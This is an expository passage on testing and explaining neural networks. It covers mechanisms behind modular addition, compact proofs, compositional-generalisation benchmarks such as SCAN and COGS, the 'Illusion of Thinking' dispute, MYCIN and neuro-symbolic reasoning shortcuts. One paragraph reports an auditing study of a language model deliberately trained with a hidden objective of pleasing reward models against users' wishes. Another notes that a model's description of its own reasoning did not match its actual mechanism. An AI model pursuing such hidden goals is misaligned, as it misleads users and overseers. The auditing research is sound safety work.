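|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, this factor is 1 if *a* and *b* are equal, 0.71 if they are three hours apart and 0 if they are six hours apart. In the last case, the midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

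Networks overcome this weakness by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One Pizza network was 100% accurate with six circles but only 32.8% accurate when restricted to one. For each circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the scores of a Pizza network like this one, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

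Both kinds of network answer every validation question correctly, so we can't tell them apart by their track records. Knowing the mechanism also lets us predict which inputs have the least margin for error, and so which ones to test first if someone compresses the network or adds noise to its calculations.

Most of the networks in the study fitted neither explanation. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues found that others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later work to analyze. Researchers therefore have to recheck an explanation, like a stress test result, for each new network.

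### Explanations that yield proofs

Plausible explanations of a network are easy to produce, but it is hard to know how much of the network's behaviour they cover. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure this by turning an explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

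Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, which is enough for the network to pick it. The copying is less dependable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four are that small, which happens about once in 7,000 inputs.

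A proof can use this account to avoid checking most of the inputs one by one. For example, the order of the numbers hardly affects the network, so the proof can group many sequences together and assume the worst order for each group. The table compares four of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Strategy | Computing steps | Proven accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9 |
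| Analyse the network's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2 |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 2 million | 34.9 |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer steps than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. The shorter proofs lose much more because they must assume that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover does as much damage as possible. Ordinary ablation sets those parts to zero or an average value instead. In practice, the unexplained parts mostly look like harmless noise, but nobody knows how they combine, so the worst-case allowance grows with each component. Gross and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

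Unlike an ordinary explanation, each proof strategy gives a valid lower bound for any network of the same design, even if the explanation behind it doesn't fit that network. A wrong explanation therefore makes the guarantee weak but not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. For the four-number task, however, trying every input is feasible and gives a better result. The method will be useful only for tasks with too many inputs to try, and the unexplained noise is likely to be worse there.

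### How a language model adds

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for mechanisms in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the model from units that each respond to a recognisable pattern. They then traced which units influenced a given answer and tested the result by suppressing or activating the corresponding patterns in the original model.

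When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two methods at once. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of the mechanism, even when the answer is right.

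Testers can use the explanation to look for a specific error that they couldn't predict from a list of correct sums. If the rough estimate is too far off but the last digit is correct, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what happened. The account of modular addition is much closer to complete.

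### Whether explanation tools find faults

To catch an unreliable network, users only need an explanation that exposes the fault, even if it is incomplete. In the best-known example, a tool called LIME showed that a network for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. LIME makes many small changes to one input, measures how the network's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. If a network diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

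Snow is easy to recognise as a mistake once a picture highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in training images and confirmed that the networks relied on them. Then they tried three types of tool:

- Feature attribution highlights the pixels that most affect the output.
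- Concept activation measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, influences it.
- Training point ranking lists the training examples that contributed most to it.

None of the explanation tools was effective at revealing an unknown shortcut, especially when the shortcut was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. Feature attribution also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in networks that didn't use it. Users could therefore clear a faulty network or reject a sound one. Grote and colleagues add that attackers can fool leading explanation tools and that different tools can disagree about the same network, so the tools themselves need a track record.

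A single element of a language model's internal activations often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns a large collection of patterns and expresses the activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers don't have to choose the patterns in advance. They label each one afterward by looking at the texts that trigger it.

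Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested such tools in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with the hidden goal of doing whatever it believed would earn a high score from the systems that rate AI answers, even if users would not want it. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams that didn't know the goal then investigated the model. Three teams found the goal using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and well-chosen prompts. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the goal.

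The result supports examining a model's internals, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, since the winning teams had both the weights and the training data. The teams also knew that there was something to find. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has a hidden goal, and failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

Sparse autoencoders have done less well in comparisons with simpler methods. They are usually compared with probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful, directly from the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 datasets, including under conditions expected to favour the autoencoders, such as few examples, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. The autoencoders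 did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over the simpler methods. In the same year, a team at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder patterns, particularly on unfamiliar data. The team made autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

Such contests suit probes, because the researchers have already named the property and labelled examples of it. A developer who wants to monitor a known risk should therefore start with a probe. A probe would not have helped the hospital with the X-ray network, because nobody had thought to label the space above the patients' shoulders. The clearest reason to use sparse autoencoders is to find faults that nobody has named, but a fair test of that use needs faults that the auditors don't expect, and models without faults for comparison.

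## Whether a network has learned a rule

Researchers can rarely recover a complete algorithm from the weights of a large network, but they can test its behaviour for signs of a rule by giving it inputs that anyone who knew the rule could handle. The usual sign is systematic generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a person who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns the verb "to dax" can follow the instruction "dax twice" without further teaching.

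Interpolation can look like this ability, but it only requires handling new inputs that closely resemble several familiar ones. A network that has read many commands containing "walk around right" and "jump left twice" may handle a sentence that joins them without having any general rule for joining. Ordinary test sets mostly check interpolation because they come from the same source as the training data. Handling longer inputs is also a separate ability. Failure on them doesn't by itself show that the rule is missing, since someone who knows how to multiply can still make mistakes with 30-digit numbers.

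### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then often called connectionist models, are poor models of the human mind. In outline:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Symbolic structure explains this. If both thoughts consist of the same parts, and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together, the ability to have one thought brings the ability to have the other.
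3. The states of a connectionist network are related only by cause and effect. A network can therefore explain systematicity only by implementing a symbolic structure.
4. So networks either fail as models of thought or merely describe the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

Inference is systematic in the same way. A person who understands that A follows from "A and B" understands it whatever A and B stand for. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) stress in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could implement a symbolic system. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents their argument as a dilemma, and notes that the earliest respondents, including Paul Smolensky in 1991, also read it that way.

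Smolensky's reply was that a network can represent structure without storing each symbol as a separate piece. His method gives every word a list of numbers and every grammatical role another list, multiplies each word by its role, and adds the results:

John loves Mary = John ⊗ subject + Mary ⊗ object

The sign ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. This example omits the verb for brevity. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). For "John loves Mary", John as subject gives (1, 1, 2, 2) and Mary as object gives (3, −3, 1, −1), which add up to (4, −2, 3, 1). "Mary loves John" gives (4, 2, 3, −1) instead. No single number stands for John, but a network can recover the subject by averaging each pair of numbers. In the first sum, 4 and −2 average to 1, and 3 and 1 average to 2, which gives (1, 2), or John. Half the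 difference within each pair gives (3, 1), or Mary.

Smolensky held that such a network does more than run a symbolic program, because its operations act on all the numbers at once and the symbolic description only approximates them. This weakens the third premise, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce such representations. Woydt and colleagues point out that a training method that reliably produced compositional abilities would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism, and whether one exists is a question for experiments. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports that other critics attacked the first premise, arguing that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed.

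### "Jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test called SCAN. A network reads a command in simplified English and has to write the matching sequence of actions. The vocabulary has 13 words and six actions, which a small grammar combines into 20,910 commands. One of its rules is

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

Suppose the training data include many commands with "walk", "run" and "look", such as "walk" and "walk twice", but "jump" appears only by itself, where it means JUMP. A learner that has the rule for "x twice" can replace x with "jump" and interpret "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP.

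Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. The table gives the accuracy of the best variant on each test, averaged over five training runs.

| Commands held out for the test | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8 |
| Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3 |
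| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2 |

Picking the best of 180 variants by its test score inflates the results, which makes the 1.2% more striking. The networks scored high on "turn left" because the action for turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so it appeared in many contexts during training, while JUMP appeared only alone.

Even the success with "turn left" didn't look like rule-following. In a typical run of the variant that did best overall, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but failed on "jump right and turn left". On the long commands, some of the errors came from stopping too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

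When the training data included eight combinations with "jump", the network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that knew the rule for "twice" would need few, if any, of these examples.

### Whether the training data contain the rule

Three verbs may be too few to reveal the rule. Commands with "walk", "run" and "look" fit a list of three separate facts as well as they fit the rule that "twice" repeats any verb, which is another case of underspecification. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. A follow-up by Loula, Baroni and Lake, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), therefore used words that had already appeared in combinations during training. It tested the network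 on "jump around right" after training it on other uses of all three words. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up found considerably more generalisation but still concluded that the networks hadn't learned compositionally.

A later benchmark, COGS, tests whether a model can translate English sentences into logical form. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports the original scores as 96 to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35% on new combinations. The hardest cases put a familiar kind of phrase in a new position. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but are subjects in the test, as in "The pizza in the oven burned".

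In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) suspected that the training data contained too few kinds of noun phrase for a network to learn that they are interchangeable. They added new kinds one after another, but never the tested combination. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on the new position (%) |
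|---|---|
| Nothing of a new kind | 1.7 |
| "A dog eating a bone", as subject and object | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two kinds of phrase with invented words | 92.4 |

The first row already includes 60% more sentences of the old kinds, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gains. The extra tenses add no new kind of noun phrase, and the small gain from them is well within the variation between training runs. The same approach worked on SCAN, where small Transformers trained with 90 invented verbs reached up to 93% on combinations with "jump", compared with 3% or less without them.

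Much of the original failure therefore came from the data, not from a general inability of networks. Developers can also expect trouble with words or structures that resemble few others in the training data. But accuracy rose gradually, and with relative clauses added, it still had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs that differed only in random seed. If a network either had the rule or lacked it, scores would more likely be near 0 or 100%.

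Researchers also disagree about which tests are fair. As Moisio and colleagues describe it, Geiger and colleagues (2019) proposed that a fair training set shows each operation applied to every form of input it will meet in testing. By that standard, the test with "the pizza in the oven" is unfair. Moisio and colleagues find the standard too strict, since people easily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never met. Their objection seems right for a test of human-like ability. A network that saw too little evidence in training has still failed, but the developer may be able to fix it with more varied examples.

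### Training across many small grammars

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a network on a long series of tiny languages, one per episode, each with its own hidden grammar for turning invented words into sequences of colours. In each episode, the network sees some solved examples and has to translate new phrases from the same language. For instance, it might see that "dax" means red and "wif fep" means green green, and then have to translate "dax fep". Because meanings change between episodes, memorising words doesn't help, and training rewards the skill of working out rules from examples.

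The network, a standard Transformer, did as well as human participants and sometimes better. Devitt, writing for New York University, reports that it also beat ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the task, though that comparison is now out of date.

Woydt and colleagues dispute that the network had learned to find rules. If the names of words are ignored, 179 of the 200 evaluation episodes used a combination of operations that had already occurred among the 100,000 training episodes. The network might therefore have memorised patterns of operations and learned only to fill in the words. Accuracy on the other 21 episodes would be a better test of whether it can find rules. They also ran the published network ten times on every question and found episodes with accuracy as low as 41%. In the 41% episode, it kept confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice", although the examples distinguished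 them.

These were the worst of 200 episodes, so they are weak evidence about average performance, but they show that the skill fails on some simple grammars. Lake and Baroni claimed that their network matches people, who also make mistakes, so such errors don't refute the claim. The errors matter more to a user who wants the rule applied every time.

### Word problems with changed details

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tests whether language models have learned rules for solving GSM8K's school mathematics problems. It changes the names and numbers in a problem or adds an irrelevant clause. Suppose Mia buys four boxes of six pens and gives away five, which leaves 19. Changing Mia's name to Omar should not change the answer, so this is a metamorphic test. With seven boxes of nine pens and eight given away, the same steps give 55. If the original problem also mentions that three of the pens are blue,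 the answer is still 19, but a model that subtracts those three as well will get 16.

The 2024 models did worse when only the numbers in a problem changed, and adding irrelevant clauses lowered their scores much further. Memorised answers could explain the first result, but so could arithmetic errors, if the new numbers were larger. The second result suggests that the models had learned to use every number in a problem, which usually works because nearly every number in a school problem matters.

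A successor, *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), tests whether models can decide if any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. To separate difficulty from distraction, the researchers vary the conditions that settle the answer independently of those that only distract. They found that models can get deceptively high scores by answering "yes" too often, so the test also requires the model to give values that work, which a program can check.

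### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that grew in size while their rules stayed fixed. These models, which included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255.

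Accuracy fell as the puzzles got larger and then dropped to almost zero, at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Claude could solve the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed at an 11-move river-crossing puzzle, perhaps because its training data contained fewer examples of that puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop generalisable problem-solving skills.

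Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, crediting an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. He made three main objections:

- **Output limits.** At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Some models said that they were stopping to save space.
- **Unsolvable items.** The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, but the test counted every answer as a failure.
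- **Tool use.** When asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

The second objection is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that some items were unsolvable, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped them in a revised version. But the models had already begun to fail at three pairs, so dropping them removes little of the evidence.

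Output limits can't explain the main result either. The move list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit. He suggests that the models ended their answers early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40, and stopping early would not cause a model to make an illegal move.

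The third objection is about what the test should measure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in training data, so writing one may only show recall. Lawsen also ran few trials. Still, a program that works for any number of disks does express the rule. Writing it doesn't show that a network can carry out the rule step by step, or that it uses the rule at all. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a description of the school method of addition while its activations followed a different method.

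### Slips that add up

A system can have learned a rule and still fail on long tasks, because even rare slips compound. If every token had the same independent chance *p* of a slip, the chance of completing *n* tokens correctly would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation fits real models badly, and proposed another. In their account, a model's attention strays slightly to irrelevant tokens. These small errors add up over the length of the task, and the model picks a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

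1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

With a hypothetical noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Accuracy seems to collapse, although nothing in the system changes between short and long tasks.

They tested this on eight tasks with two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1, using 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt explained how to find which disk to move at each step. On move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds that the last 1 is third from the right, and moves the third disk. Accuracy still fell with length, roughly as the formula predicts. The one complete exception was plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors followed no smooth curve until the prompt imposed a fixed method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it was using different methods for numbers of different lengths instead of a single rule.

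A good fit is limited evidence for the mechanism, since many falling curves look alike. A version of the formula in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, report a result that is harder to explain by accumulating errors. They let a model make one Tower of Hanoi move at a time through a tool and showed it the new position after each move. The model no longer had to keep track of the disks, but its performance collapsed no later than before.

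### Results from 2026

Newer models can handle larger problems, but they still have limits. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 handled the fourth. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, all the models were perfect up to level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5.

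*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logical proofs of increasing size. Gemini 3.1 stayed close to perfect on the longer problems by one of the paper's measures, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 declined moderately. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest problems. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 did badly even on very small problems, which is hard to explain by errors accumulating over many steps.

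Both papers date from the spring, so they don't cover the strongest models of autumn 2026, but they show that the 2025 collapse points were not fixed limits of language models. The problem size at which a model fails depends on the model and the task, so a developer has to measure it for each combination of the two.

### What a pass and a failure show

Passing a test is evidence that a network has learned a rule only if the test goes beyond familiar combinations. The SCAN network that did best overall scored 99.7% on random commands, but the same design scored 0.08% on combinations with "jump". Outsiders usually can't search a commercial language model's training data, so they can't be sure that a combination is new. Problems generated after the model's release help, although their structure may still be familiar.

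Even a perfect score on new combinations shows only that the network behaves as the rule requires on the inputs tested. Different algorithms can pass the same tests, as they did in clock arithmetic, so the score doesn't show which one the network uses. A user may not care, as long as the behaviour continues outside the tested range, but a recovered algorithm is better evidence that it will than more test items.

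One failure on a valid item proves that the network doesn't apply the rule every time, but it doesn't show why. The network may lack the rule, may never have had enough evidence to learn it, or may have slipped while carrying it out. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish these explanations. Errors that appear only in long tasks, at different places in each run, look like slips. If a network gets longer commands right but fails on a short one such as "jump right and turn left", the error doesn't look like a slip.

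The right fix depends on whether the model has learned the wrong rule or makes mistakes in applying the right one. If it makes mistakes in applying the right rule, it can write the rule as a program and let a computer run it. This won't help if the model has learned the wrong rule, because the program will be wrong too.

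## What symbolic systems guarantee and what hybrids add

Symbolic systems reason only by running explicit rules, which a computer applies the same way at every step. They store their facts and rules in a form called a knowledge representation.

### Two rules about ancestors

Suppose a program has to answer questions about a family tree. It stores three facts: Ann is a parent of Bob, Bob is a parent of Cara, and Cara is a parent of Dan. It also has two rules:

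1. If X is a parent of Y, then X is an ancestor of Y.
2. If X is a parent of Y, and Y is an ancestor of Z, then X is an ancestor of Z.

The program can then show that Ann is an ancestor of Dan:

- Cara is a parent of Dan, so by rule 1 Cara is an ancestor of Dan.
- Bob is a parent of Cara, so by rule 2 Bob is an ancestor of Dan.
- Ann is a parent of Bob, so by rule 2 Ann is an ancestor of Dan.

Anyone who doubts the answer can trace each line back to one rule and the facts it used. The rules also work at any depth. For an ancestor *n* generations back, the program uses rule 1 once and rule 2 *n* − 1 times, so a thousand generations need more computing time but no new rule. In a single line of descent, the program can derive 500,500 ancestor relations from 1,000 parent facts. In contrast, the recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni tested mostly failed on commands that needed longer action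 sequences than any in training.

### Soundness and completeness

A statement follows from a set of facts and rules if it is true in every situation in which all of them are true. An inference method is sound if it derives only statements that follow, and complete if it can derive every statement that follows. In symbols, with K for the facts and rules and *s* for a statement:

Soundness: if K ⊢ *s*, then K ⊨ *s*

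Completeness: if K ⊨ *s*, then K ⊢ *s*

Here K ⊢ *s* means that the method can derive *s* from K, and K ⊨ *s* means that *s* follows from K.

A program that stops after using rule 2 five times is sound but incomplete, because it never finds an ancestor seven generations back. A program that calls everyone an ancestor of everyone finds all the true ancestors, but it is unsound. Prolog, a widely used logic programming language, can also be incomplete in practice, because it tries conditions in the order the programmer wrote them, and some ways of writing rule 2 send it into an endless loop.

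Soundness guarantees true conclusions only if the facts and rules are true. If the program wrongly lists Bob as Cara's parent, it will still validly derive that Ann and Bob are ancestors of Cara and Dan. Four of its six ancestor relations then rest on a false fact.

Missing facts cause a different problem. If the program can't derive that Eve is an ancestor of Dan, this shows only that the stored facts don't imply it. Many programs treat whatever they can't derive as false, which is reasonable for a complete railway timetable but not for a family tree with lost records.

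### Inspecting and correcting what a system knows

A developer can search a rule base for every rule that mentions "parent". Network weights have no such entries, and even the best tools recover only part of what a large network computes.

A rule base is also easier to correct. If the developer deletes the fact about Bob and Cara, the program stops deriving the four relations that depended on it, unless other facts support them. To correct a network, the developer can retrain it on new examples or change some of its weights, but either may alter unrelated answers. This happened when Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for one sum.

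A program can also search a rule base for contradictions. Suppose the developer adds a rule that nobody is their own ancestor, and a clerk then enters Dan as a parent of Ann. The program derives that Ann is her own ancestor and can list the facts responsible. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so one bad entry could make all conclusions worthless. To check a network, a tester usually has to compare its answers to related questions, which can reveal a contradiction but can't rule one out.

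These advantages shrink as the rule base grows. A person can read 500 rules but can't realistically check all 124,750 pairs for conflicts, and some conflicts involve more than two rules. An automatic search for contradictions can take impractically long in the worst case, for the same reason that verifying networks can. A consistent rule base can still be false. If the clerk had swapped parent and child in every entry, the program would find no conflict, but every ancestor relation would be backwards.

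### How MYCIN compared with doctors

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used rules about infectious diseases to recommend antibiotics. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions rated these prescriptions, along with the treatment the patients had actually received, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

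| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (%) | Cases acceptable to most raters | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Medical student | 30 | 1 | 3 |

The study shows that a rule base could match specialists on a hard medical task. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two of 80 ratings, which is too few to show that it was better than every doctor. Several of MYCIN's developers were among the authors, but the blinding makes bias in the program's favour unlikely.

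Yu and colleagues concluded that the data "demonstrate the program's reliability", but ten cases are limited evidence for such a strong claim. If each case had the same independent chance of an uncovered infection, ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers also chose the cases for variety and difficulty, so the results don't estimate how MYCIN would have done on ordinary patients. They report that tests on several hundred other cases confirmed MYCIN's competence.

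They credit MYCIN's performance partly to its thoroughness. A doctor may fail to think of rare diseases, but the program never omits them "once information about them has been added". Its main weakness is that it depends on that information. A system with rules only for infections cannot recognise that a headache comes from a bleed in the brain. Computer scientists call such a system brittle, because it can perform like an expert inside the domain its rules describe and be useless just outside it.

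### The work that rules require

Extending a symbolic system's domain takes work. MYCIN first covered bloodstream infections, and its developers had to add knowledge about meningitis and evaluate the program again. They drew on specialists' experience, published case series and hundreds of records from three hospitals.

They also had to keep the rules current. In one of the ten cases, the best advice on a drug combination was so new that it appeared only in recent specialist journals. MYCIN had it because its developers updated the program often. Without those updates, the program would have kept recommending the older treatment, even though each recommendation followed correctly from its rules.

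Exceptions add to the work of writing rules. A rule that recommends penicillin for an infection needs an exception for patients with an allergy, and perhaps an exception to that exception if no other drug works. In classical logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so learning about the allergy would leave the penicillin recommendation in place. Developers therefore write such rules with "unless", or use logics in which new facts can cancel earlier conclusions, but they still have to think of each exception. Ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, and few experts have considered them all.

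MYCIN also didn't examine patients. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the program asks questions and the user types the answers. A doctor had already looked at the patient's skin and decided that the marks were purpura, a rash caused by bleeding under the skin. This step from raw input to symbols is hard to write as rules, but neural networks do it well.

### Ten symbols at 98%

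Suppose a network reads ten symbols from a form, each correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all ten correctly is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

A sound program that needs all ten symbols therefore starts from at least one false fact on about 18% of forms. With 50 symbols, the chance of reading them all correctly falls to 36%. To read all ten correctly on 99% of forms, the network would need about 99.9% accuracy per symbol.

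Independence is a strong assumption, since a smudged form can cause errors in several symbols at once. The share of forms with no errors could be anywhere from 80%, if no form had more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fell on the same 2% of forms. Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range, so a developer should measure how often whole forms are right instead of calculating it from the accuracy on single symbols.

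Rules can catch some of these errors. A program with the rule that parents are older than their children can reject a form on which a mother was born in 1987 and her son in 1937, and send it to a person to check. It can't catch a misreading that produces a plausible date.

### A network that feeds a logic program

A hybrid, or neural-symbolic, system combines a network with explicit rules. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language for such systems, in which a rule can call a network. In the standard example, the system receives pictures of two handwritten digits and must add the digits shown. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended account, gives roughly this rule: the sum of two pictures is N if the first shows X, the second shows Y, and N is X + Y.

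The network doesn't have to commit itself to one digit per picture. It gives a probability for every digit, and the program adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that produce a given sum:

P(sum = *s*) = Σᵢ P(first = *i*) × P(second = *s* − *i*)

Suppose the network gives the first picture a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 6. The sum then has a 72% chance of being 8, 18% of being 9, 8% of being 13 and 2% of being 14.

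The same formula lets the system learn from sums alone, without labels for the individual digits. If the correct sum is 9, the only pair that fits is 3 and 6, so training raises the probability that the first picture is a 3 and the second is a 6.

For longer numbers, the programmer keeps the digit network and adds a rule that multiplies by ten for each place. The network never has to learn to carry, and the addition is correct for numbers of any length. But the network can still misread digits. At 98% accuracy per digit, it reads all eight digits of two four-digit numbers correctly about 85% of the time.

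A developer can check a short program instead of testing whether such a system can add. All the remaining doubt is about the digit reader, which needs the same tests as any other image classifier, including tests on unfamiliar handwriting.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Testing only a hybrid system's final answers can miss errors in the neural network that reads its inputs. For example, a system that adds two digits might be trained only on pairs of one even and one odd digit. The network could learn to read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower, so that a 2 and a 5 become a 3 and a 4, which still add up to 7. Despite misreading every digit, the system would get every training sum right, and every test sum too if the test pairs follow the same pattern. But given a 2 and a 4, it would answer 8 instead of 6.

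*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses reasoning shortcuts, in which a hybrid satisfies its rules and gives accurate answers even though its concepts have the wrong meanings.

More training data doesn't always keep a network from confusing one concept with another. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, and every red light for a pedestrian, still stops exactly when it should. Even if the training data included every combination of the two, this network would make the same stopping decisions as a correct one.

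The confusion causes harm once something else depends on the concepts. If the developer adds a rule to sound the horn for pedestrians, the car will sound it at red lights and stay silent when a person steps into the road. The confusion also undermines the trace that makes symbolic systems attractive. Even with no pedestrian present, the car's log would record that it stopped for one and give a valid derivation.

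Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, trace the problem to the training loss. If the loss depends only on the final answer, the correct concepts and the confused ones can both minimise it, so training does not favour the correct ones. They also examine the limits of two natural remedies.

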